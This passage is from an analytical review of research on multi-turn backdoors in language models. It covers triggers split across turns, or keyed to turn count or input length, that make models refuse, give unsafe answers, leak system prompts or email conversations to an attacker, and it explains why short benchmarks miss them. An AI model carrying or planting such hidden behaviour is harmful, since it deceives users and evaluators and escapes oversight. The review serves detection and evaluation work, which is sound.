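Chen and colleagues also have some evidence on how the distance between the trigger and the attacker's sentence affects the attack success rate. In one experiment, they put the trigger only in the first message or two of each poisoned training conversation, leaving five or seven sentences between it and the attacker's sentence at the end. The resulting models had an attack success rate of roughly 60% to 70% in 1,000 test conversations, compared with about 99% when the trigger appeared throughout. These models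 were also trained on fewer triggers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from distance.

The remaining studies mostly do not test the effect of spacing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the harmful request comes immediately after the reply containing the trigger word. Their attack, as described, allows the word to appear much earlier in the conversation, but they note that they have yet to test whether its effect persists over longer gaps. In their mixed setting, Yang and colleagues always put the harmful topic last, because a harmless question gives the model nothing unsafe to answer.

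### When the trigger is depth or length

A backdoor triggered by the turn number avoids the problem of spacing because its trigger has no separate parts. Lu and colleagues trained four models to behave normally for eight turns and to give a fixed sentence at every turn from the ninth onward. Attack success rates ranged from 96.04% to 99.43% across the four models. This range is much narrower than in Tong and colleagues' experiments, but Lu and colleagues' main experiment also covers fewer variations.

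All the training conversations came from one collection, UltraChat. Lu and colleagues then tested the same models on conversations from two other collections, which differ in topic, style and length. The average ASR was 91.73%, ranging from 88.52% for LLaMA to 93.97% for DeepSeek. They conclude that the models learned a link between conversation depth and the target behaviour that carries over to new material. The result supports this, but the drop of about six points suggests that the models also relied partly on features of the training conversations.

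The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported a higher average ASR (99.52%) and a higher ASR across instruction datasets (99.19%). It described backdoors that fire at designated turns, such as every second one, while the current version tests a backdoor that stays on from the ninth turn. The two averages may therefore measure different things, so the change from 99.52% to 98.10% isn't necessarily a correction. The later figures are the ones to use, particularly for unfamiliar conversations, where they are more than seven points lower.

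Later turns usually come with more text, so a model that seems to count turns might be responding to length. Lu and colleagues checked this on their DeepSeek model, whose ASR at the ninth turn was about 97% whether the conversations averaged 1,800 or 3,900 tokens. At the eighth turn of conversations averaging about 3,800 tokens, the backdoor stayed inactive in 99.84% of cases. These results suggest that the model responds to the number of turns rather than the amount of text.

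Wen and colleagues built a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input, regardless of the number of turns. Most of their tests use single inputs. The models sort news articles into four topics, and the backdoor makes them give one particular topic whenever the article's token count reaches a minimum, falls within a set range, or equals an exact number.

Qwen3 and Phi-4 gave the attacker's label every time under all three conditions. Gemma-3 did so in 96.88% of trials with the exact length and 99.49% with the minimum length. On two other tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) with a minimum length was 99.56% for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 99.92% for general knowledge. On the news task, the target label is correct for about a quarter of the articles, so a clean model gives it about 25% of the time, and the backdoor accounts for about 72 to 75 percentage points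 of the ASR.

To find which signal the models use, Wen and colleagues also took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the minimum of 90, and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. When they added the same amount to every position, the model gave the attacker's label at its natural rate of 24.2%. Doubling the distance between neighbouring positions raised this rate to 81.7%, and tripling the distance raised it to 100%. Since the text was unchanged, the backdoor must have been responding to the distance between token positions.

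Ordinary training data would contain some long texts with correct labels, which contradict the hidden rule. When Wen and colleagues mixed in 100 such examples, the ASR was 94.90% for the minimum-length rule, 86.71% for the range and 78.12% for the exact length. They describe the exact rule as the most fragile, but the percentages suggest that it was tested on only 32 inputs. The backdoor would then have fired on 25 of them, compared with 31 when there were only 20 contradictory examples. The drop for the range rule is better evidence because it probably comes from 158 inputs.

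Backdoors fire less precisely when the model has to do more than choose a label. In one experiment, a model was supposed to reveal its hidden system prompt once the user's message reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, and reached 100% only at 67 tokens. Whenever the backdoor fired, the model copied the prompt correctly, even though it had never seen that prompt in training. Wen and colleagues attribute the imprecise threshold to models representing neighbouring positions very similarly.

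Their multi-turn experiment is the closest to ordinary use. A simulated user chats normally, and once the conversation is long enough, the model is meant to produce a command that emails the conversation to the attacker. It did so in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78.1% of longer ones (25 of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 89%). In 24 of those 32, the email also contained the right text, although the check covered only its first 30 tokens.

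The ASR does not measure how often ordinary users would trigger the backdoor. A backdoor with an ASR of 98% from the ninth turn affects nearly all users who reach that turn but none who stop earlier. A distributed trigger may never appear in ordinary use.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The studies differ both in the kind of trigger they use and in what the model is meant to do when the trigger appears, and some behaviours are easier to produce than others. The ASR column alone therefore doesn't show whether one kind of trigger works better than another.

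A fixed sentence is probably the easiest output for a backdoor to produce, because it is the same every time and the model needs to learn only when to start it. The particular sentence seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues tried three, including a link and a favourable opinion about a brand of car, and report an attack success rate of nearly 100% with a multi-turn trigger for each.

Needless refusals also have a standard form, which chat models can already produce. Refusing harmless requests only when the trigger is present is harder, and some of Tong and colleagues' Llama-3 models did not fully learn to do it.

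Unsafe answers look like the hardest target because the model has to give a different, relevant reply to each request and act against its safety training. On that reasoning, the attack success rate should be highest for fixed sentences and lowest for unsafe answers.

The published figures don't follow that order. Three of the studies used Mistral models, and the results were:

- 79% to 99.65% for needless refusals (Tong and colleagues)
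- between 96% and 99.4% for a fixed sentence (Lu and colleagues)
- 100% for unsafe answers, at all three poisoning rates (Zhang and colleagues, with their main trigger word)

One possible reason is that unsafe answers are easier to elicit than they seem. The model already knows how to write them, and safety training mainly affects whether it does. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in their Llama-2 model. Just before the model answered a harmful request, they measured how strongly its internal activity pointed in a direction that earlier research had identified as corresponding to refusal. They compared 100 pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the previous reply contained the trigger word or an ordinary word in its place. The refusal signal was weaker with the trigger word in 95 pairs, but the average fell only from 71.04 to 67.89.

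A small shift like this could be enough to change whether the model refuses or complies. If so, the backdoor would not need to teach the model anything about the content of its answers. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one model. Repeating the measurement on a clean model would show whether the word has an effect even without a backdoor.

The other reason is that the three tests are not equally strict. Zhang and colleagues don't specify their scoring rules, which may count a wider range of replies as successes than Tong and colleagues' similarity test does. Tong and colleagues also started from the first version of Mistral-7B, without its chat training, while Zhang and colleagues used a later version already trained to follow instructions. A gap of ten or twenty points could therefore come from the trigger, the behaviour, the judge or the model.

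Comparisons within a single study avoid some of these problems. Wen and colleagues used the same general kind of trigger for two behaviours, and the ASR was more than 96% for a news label and 78.1% for an email command in a growing chat. More complicated behaviours may be less reliable, but the email conversations were also longer and less controlled, which could explain some of the difference. Lu and colleagues come closer to changing only the target behaviour, since their fixed sentence and their shortened answers both start at the ninth turn, but there is no ASR for the shortened answers.

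Results are hard to rank even when two studies test the same behaviour. For unsafe answers, Yang and colleagues report a 94% success rate on Vicuna, and Zhang and colleagues report 100% on Gemma. These rates don't show that Gemma's backdoor is more reliable, because their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely and only Yang and colleagues' test also required a safe answer to the first question.

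## Do backdoored models stay helpful and harmless on clean inputs?

Many of the published models appear to stay helpful and harmless on clean inputs in tests, but some clearly do not. Yang and colleagues found little difference between backdoored and clean Vicuna-7B models in the quality of ordinary answers or the refusal of harmful requests. At the other extreme, one of Tong and colleagues' Llama-3-8B models gave the backdoor's refusal in more than a third of conversations that contained no part of the trigger.

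A backdoored model may never give the attacker's reply on clean inputs and still write worse answers than before, so false activation needs to be tested separately from helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the five main studies measured all three directly against a clean model.

| Study | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 ratings of 100 answers | Refusal rates, compared with a clean model | Only as missed refusals |
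| Zhang and colleagues | MT-Bench | Refusal rates, with no clean model | Only as missed refusals |
| Lu and colleagues | MMLU, MT-Bench and GPT-4 ratings | Not measured | Attacker's sentence before the ninth turn |
| Tong and colleagues | No comparison with a clean model | Not measured | Backdoor refusals without the complete trigger |
| Chen and colleagues | Perplexity, which is not a measure of helpfulness | Not measured | Not measured for their own attack |

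### Do the answers get worse?

Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate answers to 100 ordinary requests on a scale of 1 to 10, considering qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail.

| Model | Clean | Backdoor with two harmful topics | Backdoor with one harmless and one harmful topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 7.57 | 7.63 | 7.13 |
| Vicuna-7B | 8.96 | 8.68 | 8.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.01 | 8.97 | 8.85 |

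Five of the six backdoored models scored lower than their clean versions, and the average change was −0.16 points. It is hard to tell whether this loss is real, because the paper reports only average ratings, not how much they varied. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of 100 ratings would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Vicuna's drop of 0.28 would be well within that margin, and TinyLlama's drop of 0.44 would be on the edge.

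Lu and colleagues used two standard benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects and mostly tests knowledge and some reasoning. The model only has to pick an answer, so a decline in its writing would hardly affect the score. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions with follow-ups, and a strong language model rates the replies out of 10. This score is much closer to what people mean by helpfulness, but it depends on the rating model's preferences and on a small set of questions.

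The abstract says that the backdoored models retain 97.78% of the clean models' utility. This number is the mean of two others, 100.89% for MMLU and 94.67% for MT-Bench:

(100.89 + 94.67) ÷ 2 = 97.78

The backdoored models did slightly better than the clean ones on MMLU and noticeably worse on MT-Bench, and the average hides the loss behind the gain. The MMLU figure is itself an average of four ratios:

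| Model | Clean MMLU | Backdoored MMLU | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.472 | 0.461 | 97.7% |
| Qwen | 0.724 | 0.727 | 100.4% |
| Mistral | 0.593 | 0.616 | 103.9% |
| DeepSeek | 0.565 | 0.574 | 101.6% |

Mistral's gain of 2.3 percentage points accounts for most of the amount above 100%. On MT-Bench, Qwen's score fell 12%, from 7.95 to 7.00, and LLaMA's fell nearly 7%, from 6.24 to 5.83. The other two models must have kept an average of about 98.6% of their scores for the overall MT-Bench average to be 94.67%. The loss is therefore concentrated in Qwen and LLaMA, and a user of the backdoored Qwen would get a model that is 12% worse on this test, not 2%.

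Reporting MMLU scores as "retained utility" also makes them look better. Each question has four options, so a LLaMA model that guessed at random would score about 25% and still retain 53% of its clean score.

Counting false activations detects only the attacker's exact sentence, so Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the clean and backdoored models on the same turns, before the backdoor was meant to activate. The backdoored versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral scored 0.50, 0.42 and 0.26 points lower than the clean ones, while DeepSeek's scored 0.49 higher. Lu and colleagues describe the gaps as small, which is fair for the average of −0.17, but DeepSeek's gain again offsets much of the loss in the other three models.

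Their second set of models gives shortened answers from the ninth turn. On earlier turns, LLaMA lost 0.41 points and Qwen lost 0.35, close to their losses with the first backdoor, while Mistral's score hardly changed. The LLaMA and Qwen drops are less likely to be random variation in the ratings because similar drops appeared in two separately trained versions of each model.

Zhang and colleagues also used MT-Bench and concluded that general ability is almost unchanged. With their main trigger word, 11 of the 12 backdoored models scored below their baseline, and the average drop across all 12 was 0.18 points. With the two alternative trigger words included, 30 of 36 models scored lower. These comparisons aren't independent, because all nine backdoored versions of each model share one baseline score, and an unusually high baseline would make all nine look worse.

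Gemma's scores declined most consistently. All nine backdoored versions scored below the baseline of 4.51, and the lowest scored 3.76, a loss of 17%. This is difficult to reconcile with the paper's statement that the alternative triggers cause "no noticeable degradation in general utility". The other three models' scores mostly changed by a few tenths of a point in either direction.

The two studies' MT-Bench scores shouldn't be compared. Lu and colleagues cite MT-Bench-101, a later benchmark with a similar name, and their clean Llama-2-7B scores 6.24, while Zhang and colleagues' baseline scores 5.20.

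### Is the backdoor to blame?

Any fine-tuning can change how a model writes, so a backdoored model's lower score on clean inputs may not come from the backdoor. The best comparison is with a clean model that had the same ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues made this comparison, which is a good reason to give the small differences they found more weight than the number of test questions alone would suggest.

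The other two comparisons are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compare their backdoored models with "baseline" models, and Lu and colleagues use "corresponding" clean models, but neither group states in the main text whether those models had equivalent fine-tuning without the backdoor. If the reference models are the developers' original releases, fine-tuning on new conversations could explain Qwen's loss of 0.95 points. It could also explain Mistral's gain on MMLU, since there is no obvious reason for a backdoor to improve exam results.

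Someone who receives the finished model gets worse answers either way, so the distinction matters mostly for the claim that planting a backdoor damages a model. These results can't establish that claim.

### Perplexity and clean accuracy

Chen and colleagues used perplexity to check that their chatbots still worked normally. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one word at a time. For a text of N words, it is:

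perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. A model that assigned every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better.

Multi-turn backdoors made almost no difference to DialoGPT's perplexity. The clean model had a perplexity of 4.07, while the backdoored models averaged 4.06 when the triggers were interjections and 4.08 when they were punctuation marks. The twelve individual backdoored models ranged from 4.01 to 4.18.

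Text can have low perplexity without being helpful. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" to everything would produce very predictable text. Chen and colleagues describe the score as applying to the generated responses. If so, false activations could lower the perplexity, which would look like an improvement. Suppose a backdoored model repeated the attacker's sentence, which advertises a link, so often that it made up 5% of all the words, and the model was certain of each of those words. If nothing else changed, the perplexity would fall from 4.07 to 4.07^0.95, or about 3.79.

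Perplexity can reveal severe damage, such as a model that no longer produces fluent English, but it can't show that the backdoor stays inactive on clean inputs. The only false activation rates in the paper are for an earlier attack that Chen and colleagues use as motivation. For their own attack, they show a few Telegram chats that continue normally without the trigger, but they don't measure how often this happens.

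Tong and colleagues report "clean accuracy", which they define as one minus the attack success rate (ASR) on conversations without the trigger. This doesn't measure helpfulness, because any reply that doesn't resemble the backdoor's refusal counts as correct. A model that gave an irrelevant answer to every question would have a clean accuracy of 100%.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses "clean accuracy" differently, to mean the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. This was about 88% for the models tested, and it would fall if the backdoored model lost factual knowledge.

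The version used by Tong and colleagues sets an upper limit on helpfulness, because a model that refuses 36% of ordinary requests can be helpful on at most 64%. Their Mistral models score nearly 100%, but the answers could still be unhelpful. They also ran MT-Bench, but only to compare backdoored models with and without a defence. Without a clean model in the comparison, those results don't show how the backdoor affected the quality of the answers.

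### Do the models still refuse harmful requests?

Yang and colleagues measured refusal rates on two sets of 100 questions. One set covered harmful subjects unrelated to the trigger, and the other covered a harmful trigger topic appearing on its own.

| Model | Version | Unrelated harmful subjects | One harmful trigger topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Clean | 96% | 95% |
| | Two harmful topics | 94% | 92% |
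| | One harmless, one harmful | 91% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7B | Clean | 96% | 94% |
| | Two harmful topics | 98% | 96% |
| | One harmless, one harmful | 98% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean | 95% | 97% |
| | Two harmful topics | 96% | 93% |
| | One harmless, one harmful | 95% | 92% |

The backdoored Vicuna models refused slightly more often than the clean one. The largest fall in refusals was in TinyLlama, from 95% to 88% on the harmful trigger topic. This would be a serious change if it were real, because the share of unsafe answers would have more than doubled, from 5% to 12%.

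With 100 questions per model, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100)

For p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.88, this gives 7 ± 7.7 percentage points, or roughly −1 to 15. The backdoored model might refuse as often as the clean one, or it might refuse 15 points less often. The result doesn't establish either that the backdoor harmed the model or that safety was preserved. The interval includes a change that anyone deploying the model would care about, even though a difference that isn't statistically significant is often read as no difference.

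The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Both models probably answered the same 100 questions, in which case comparing them question by question would be more informative. The clean model failed on 5 questions and the backdoored one on 12. If those 12 included all 5, then 7 questions went from a safe answer to an unsafe one and none went the other way. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 1.6% of the time. If the models shared only 3 failures, the split would be 9 to 2, and the probability would be about 6.5%. Finding the actual overlap requires the individual answers, not just the published percentages.

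A larger test would also help. A researcher would need about 245 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 88%, again treating the answers as independent. Showing that safety was preserved would take more questions. If both models really refused 95% of the time, narrowing the interval to two points either side would take about 900 per model.

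Across all six backdoored models, refusals on the harmful trigger topic fell by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 points on unrelated subjects. A backdoor that activated slightly on part of its trigger would produce this pattern, because the trigger topic is half of the trigger. However, the 2.5-point fall is small enough that chance could explain it.

Refusals fell more clearly in the same paper's side experiments, which use single messages. A TinyLlama backdoor with only one trigger topic reduced refusals on unrelated harmful subjects from 96% to 86%, a drop with an interval of about 2 to 18 points. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues put both trigger topics into one instruction. Refusals on a harmful trigger topic alone fell from 96% to 87% in both models they tested, and refusals on unrelated subjects fell from 65% to 54% in one model and from 75% to 63% in the other.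 These results show that a backdoor can weaken refusals well outside its trigger, but they don't show what happens when triggers are spread over a conversation.

### Refusals when the trigger word is missing

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 100 conversations in which a harmful request followed an ordinary first turn. With the main trigger word, refusal rates were between 96% and 100%. With the two alternative words, they averaged about 94% and 95%, and the lowest refusal rate was 87%, for DeepSeek-R1 at the highest poisoning rate.

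They give no refusal rates for the models before the backdoor was added, so a rate of 96% is hard to interpret. The original model could have refused 96% or 100% of the same requests. Comparing the backdoored versions with one another helps a little. At the same poisoning rate, DeepSeek-R1 refused 99% of harmful requests when backdoored with the main trigger word and 87% when backdoored with the alternative. The interval for this difference is about 5 to 19 points, so at least one of these backdoors changed the model's behaviour on clean inputs.

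Conversations in which the opening question did not draw out the trigger word are a harder test, because they are clean inputs that otherwise resemble triggered conversations. Eight of the 12 models refused more than 95% of harmful requests in these conversations. The Gemma model at a 5% poisoning rate refused only 82.67% (probably 62 out of 75, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 90%).

The same Gemma model refused 99% of harmful requests after an ordinary first turn. The gap of about 16 points is too large to be chance, so these opening questions seem to weaken refusals even when the trigger word never appears. Perhaps the model learned to respond to subjects where the word would fit, as well as to the word itself, and the questions steer the reply towards those subjects. The original Gemma might also refuse less often after such questions, which is another reason a clean baseline would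 be useful. Either way, the paper's claim that the backdoor bypasses refusals "only" after the trigger word appears is too strong for this model.

Zhang and colleagues also made ordinary requests after the trigger word had appeared. With the main trigger word, the judge, GPT-4o, counted between 97% and 100% of the replies as normal. They had instructed it to check only for harmful content and to ignore quality, relevance and correctness, so an irrelevant answer would pass. The result shows that the trigger word does not make the models produce harmful content in response to ordinary requests, but it does not show that the models remain helpful.

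### How often does the backdoor fire with no trigger at all?

The backdoor almost never fires without the trigger in some models and fires often in others. Tong and colleagues trained nine backdoored versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. On conversations with no part of the trigger, the Mistral models gave the backdoor refusal at most 0.26% of the time. The Llama-3 models averaged 8.6%:

| Trigger for Llama-3-8B | 5% poisoning | 10% poisoning | 20% poisoning |
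|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 35.53% | 13.67% | 3.85% |
| Names | 8.39% | 6.75% | 6.62% |
| Searched strings | 0.04% | 0.95% | 1.60% |

The worst model, Llama-3 with rare words as triggers, had a clean accuracy of 64.47%. The published percentages fit a test set of 2,311 conversations, which would mean 821 needless refusals. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this exception and describe clean accuracy in the other cases as nearly 100%. But with names as triggers, it was between 91.6% and 93.4%, so about one ordinary conversation in 12 to 15 ended in a refusal.

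With rare words as triggers, more poisoning reduced false activation from 35.53% to 3.85% and also increased the attack success rate. With searched strings, false activation rose slightly as poisoning increased, so more poisoning does not always reduce false activation.

The turn-based backdoors of Lu and colleagues were much more precise. Across four models, the attacker's sentence appeared on 0.04% of turns before the ninth. With 9,100 such turns in the test set, the per-model rates correspond to about ten false activations for LLaMA, four for Mistral and one each for Qwen and DeepSeek. Yet Qwen, with only about one false activation, lost 0.95 points on MT-Bench.

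False activation was also more common in unfamiliar conversations, averaging 1.05% on two other dialogue collections, about 25 times the original rate. If each turn were independent, a user would have about an 8% chance of seeing the attacker's sentence too early over eight turns, compared with 0.3% at the original rate.

Measuring rates this low requires large tests. If a backdoor never fires in 100 clean conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies backdoors that make AI agents leak private information, used 5,000 ordinary queries for each configuration. The backdoor fired by mistake on 0.8% to 1.2% of them when the trigger was one word, 0.2% to 0.3% when it required two, and about 0.1% when it required more. The backdoored models scored less than 1% lower on MT-Bench, so their general quality was close to normal.

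### What does part of the trigger do?

A random set of ordinary conversations will rarely contain even one part of a distributed trigger, so a low false activation rate doesn't show that the backdoor activates only when all the parts are present. To test this, researchers have to insert the parts one at a time, as Tong and colleagues did for all 18 of their models.

The Mistral models rarely refused when only one part of the trigger was present, doing so in 2.7% of conversations on average. The text makes a minor error in saying that this rate was below 10% in every case for Mistral. The results table has 10.99%, or about one in nine conversations (probably 127 out of 1,155), for the first name alone at a 5% poisoning rate.

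The Llama-3 models averaged 23%, and 12 of their 18 partial-trigger rates were above 10%. Some examples show how differently these models behave:

| Llama-3-8B model | No part | First part only | Second part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, 5% poisoning | 35.53% | 38.32% | 37.75% | 74.98% |
| Rare words, 10% poisoning | 13.67% | 30.62% | 59.83% | 89.00% |
| Names, 20% poisoning | 6.62% | 42.13% | 9.44% | 89.70% |
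| Searched strings, 5% poisoning | 0.04% | 44.03% | 3.64% | 64.76% |
| Searched strings, 10% poisoning | 0.95% | 0.42% | 2.51% | 85.19% |

In the first row, one part of the trigger adds only two or three points to the refusal rate of a model that already refuses too much. In the second row, the second part alone raises the refusal rate from about 14% to nearly 60%, the highest in the study for one part appearing once. The model with searched strings at 5% poisoning looks almost perfect on ordinary conversations, with probably one false activation in 2,311, but the first part of its trigger alone sets off the refusal 44% of the time. Adding the second part raises the rate to only 65%, so the first part accounts for most of the effect. The last row shows how a distributed trigger is supposed to behave.

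Tong and colleagues also tested what happens when the first part appears twice and the second part never appears. This is still a partial trigger, so the model should answer normally. On Mistral, the results depended on the kind of trigger:

| Trigger for Mistral-7B | First part once | First part twice |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.95–5.19% | 18.87–73.77% |
| Names | 1.64–10.99% | 0.09–0.26% |
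| Searched strings | 0–1.47% | 5.89–75.58% |

The 75.58% could be a copying error, because the figure beside it in the original table, for a different test, is identical. But two other models reached about 74%, so the pattern does not depend on that one result. The rare-word model at 20% poisoning refused in 0.95% of conversations when the first part appeared once and in 73.77% when it appeared twice.

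Their explanation is that models with nonsensical triggers learn partly to count them, while models with name triggers learn which names are involved. This fits the data well, since a model following a rule such as "refuse if both of the first two messages contain something odd" would respond normally to a single part of the trigger but wrongly refuse when that part is repeated. This rule is looser than the secret-sharing comparison suggests, because in secret sharing a second copy of the same piece reveals nothing new.

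At 5% poisoning, the first name triggered the refusal in 10.99% of conversations when it appeared once but in only 0.17% when it appeared twice. The model may be responding to a mismatch between the two messages, which would disappear when both contain the same name, but no experiment tests this.

Lu and colleagues had more consistent results with their version that requires both a late turn and a particular word. When they tested each condition without the other, the models left out the attacker's sentence on 99.98% to 100% of turns where it should not have appeared.

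There is less evidence on partial triggers for backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Yang and colleagues report refusal rates on a single trigger topic only for the harmful topics. In their mixed setting, they do not test whether the model refuses a question about an unrelated harmful subject after the harmless topic comes up. A model that had learned to answer any question once the harmless topic appeared would pass all their clean tests.

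## Why does ordinary testing miss such a backdoor?

Ordinary testing misses a multi-turn backdoor mainly because the test conversations never contain the complete trigger. The argument has four steps:

1. A test covers only the conversations that the tester runs.
2. Without the complete trigger, a well-made backdoored model replies as the clean model would.
3. The tester calculates every score, whether it is accuracy, refusal rate or an average rating, from those replies. Both models therefore get the same scores, apart from chance.
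4. If no test conversation contains the complete trigger, the scores cannot show which model produced them, and more conversations of the same kind will not help.

A model can therefore have both a high attack success rate (ASR) and normal clean scores, because researchers measure them on separate sets of conversations, one with the trigger and one without. Even in a mixed set, a rare trigger would hardly affect the average score. If one conversation in 100,000 contained the trigger and the model failed all of those conversations, the score would fall by at most 0.001 percentage points.

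*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* illustrates the fourth step, because exposing a backdoor depended on the choice of inputs. Repeating the same ordinary prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. Starting from the same prompts but feeding each reply back to the model as its next prompt exposed backdoors in five of the six models.

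Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a formal version of the argument. Suppose a tester receives either the clean or the backdoored model, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which it is. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and m the number of inputs, and assume the models behave identically on all other inputs. From Srivastava's proof, even the best possible method of deciding is wrong with a probability of at least:

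½ × (1 − ε)^m

With ε = 1 in 100,000 and m = 10,000, this is about 45%, and tossing a coin would give 50%.

The proof assumes that the backdoored and clean models behave identically on clean inputs, which is only approximately true of the published models. With enough conversations, a tester who also had the clean model could detect small differences between the two. But any fine-tuning changes a model slightly, so a small difference would not indicate a backdoor.

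### How many conversations would it take?

If some test conversations do contain the trigger, the chance of seeing at least one activation in n independent conversations is:

1 − (1 − qs)^n

Let q be the share of conversations that contain the complete trigger, and let s be the attack success rate. Each conversation sets off the backdoor with probability qs, so the probability that none of n conversations sets it off is (1 − qs)^n.

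Take s = 0.94, the ASR that Yang and colleagues measured on Vicuna-7B with two harmful topics, and assume that q is 1 in 100,000:

| Test conversations | Chance of at least one activation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 61% |
| 319,000 | 95% |

If q is the share of conversations that contain the trigger and s is the ASR, a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor fire takes about 3 ÷ (qs) conversations when qs is small. In Srivastava's example, a trigger that appears in one input out of 1,000 takes 2,996 queries. The ASR has little influence on these numbers, since halving it only doubles the size of the test, while q can differ by factors of thousands between triggers.

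This is also why a split trigger is so much harder to find. Suppose two topics come up independently, each in one conversation out of 316. Both then come up in about one conversation out of 100,000. With the same ASR, a tester would need about 1,000 conversations to find a backdoor that responds to one of the topics, and about 319,000 to find one that needs both. Tong and colleagues argue, without giving numbers, that a more complicated trigger is less likely to come up by accident in a validation set. But real topics are not independent. Someone who asks about one kind of crime is probably more likely than average to ask about another, so q could be well above the product of the two shares.

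A large company could run 319,000 automated conversations, but it would then have to recognise the activations, of which there would be three on average. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one clean conversation in 1,000 would also produce about 319 false alarms. A fixed advertising sentence would still stand out because it is the same each time, but an unsafe answer would look like the ordinary lapses of a clean model.

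The trigger may be much more common in use than in testing. An attacker who knows it can include it every time, which makes q equal to 1. Even if q stayed at 1 in 100,000, a service with a million conversations a day would have about nine activations daily, while a test of 10,000 conversations would probably have found none.

### Tests that end too soon

A single-turn test cannot contain a trigger whose parts must appear in two different user messages. For such a test q = 0, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection for every n. The same applies to a test that stops at the eighth turn when the backdoor starts at the ninth.

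Many common tests are short. The lengths below come from three papers on multi-turn conversation, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), *Prosa* (2026) and *MT-OSC* (2026), and from *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools.

| Test or dataset | Length | Reaches a ninth turn? |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1 turn | No |
| MT-Bench | 2 turns | No |
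| Multi-IF | 3 turns | No |
| ToolACE | At most 4 turns | No |
| ToolTurns | 3 requests, plus any clarifying exchanges | Rarely, if at all |
| BFCL, multi-turn part | Very few examples above 5 turns | Rarely, if at all |
| Prosa | 1.99 user turns on average | In few conversations at most |
| MT-Eval | 6.96 turns on average | Possibly in some |
| Hy-MultiTurn | 12 to 76 turns | Yes |

The normal MMLU scores of Lu and colleagues' backdoored models reveal nothing about the ninth turn, because every MMLU question is a separate exchange.

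MT-Bench conversations have two turns, which is enough in principle for a two-part trigger. But there are only 80 conversations, and the second question in each follows up on the first, so the benchmark is unlikely to bring together two unrelated topics.

Longer tests are possible. Every conversation in Hy-MultiTurn has at least 12 turns, and *One Battle After Another* (2025) describes a system that can generate conversations of theoretically unlimited length. But Lu and colleagues point out that on a fixed budget, running longer conversations means running fewer of them and covering less variety. A budget of 9,000 replies allows 9,000 single-turn tests or 1,000 nine-turn tests. The trade-off can be worse than this, because the model has to read the earlier conversation at every turn. If all turns are the same length, a nine-turn test requires processing 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 turns' worth of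 text, unless the software reuses earlier computation.

Even a long test can miss some backdoors if it scripts the model's earlier replies. According to *One Battle After Another*, some benchmarks use a fixed script for the earlier conversation and score only the model's reply to the last message. A twelve-turn script should still trigger a backdoor that starts at turn nine, but it is a poor test for the backdoor of Zhang and colleagues. Their trigger is a word in the model's own earlier reply, and the scripted replies may not contain that word.

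A tester can also reach the right turn and fail to recognise the backdoor. When Lu and colleagues trained models to shorten their answers from the ninth turn, those answers still scored between 4.6 and 5.1 out of 10 and remained relevant to the question. Clean models often get worse in long conversations too. All nine models that Gholami and colleagues tested did worse on follow-up requests than on the first, and on Multi-IF the best model fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns. A tester who saw weaker answers at turn nine could easily attribute them to this ordinary decline. Comparing scores turn by turn would help, since a backdoor of this kind should cause a sudden drop at one turn rather than a gradual decline.

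### What better-chosen tests can find

The calculations so far assume that the tester samples conversations without any idea of what the trigger is. Srivastava also proves that when testers choose each question in light of the previous answers, m questions have at most an mε chance of hitting the trigger. But that proof uses triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, so no question is a better guess than any other. Published triggers have more structure, which a tester can use to choose better questions.

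A rule that depends only on the turn number is the easiest to expose. The lowest ASR for the ninth-turn backdoors was 88.52%, for LLaMA on unfamiliar conversations. If each conversation is an independent trial, two conversations that reach the ninth turn have about a 99% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once. Lu and colleagues also tested rules that fire at every second, third or fourth turn, and any four consecutive turns include at least one target turn for each of these rules. However, the tester does not know how many turns to run, and a test that stops at turn 20 would miss a backdoor that first fires at turn 21. If the rule also requires a particular word, long conversations without that word are clean inputs, so testing with them would still miss the backdoor.

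Testers can also find a backdoor triggered by two harmful topics. Developers who test for safety usually work from a list of harmful subjects. A list of 20 topics gives 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, few enough to try them all. If the list includes both trigger topics and the backdoor works as well as it did on Vicuna, running one conversation per pair has a 94% chance of setting it off.

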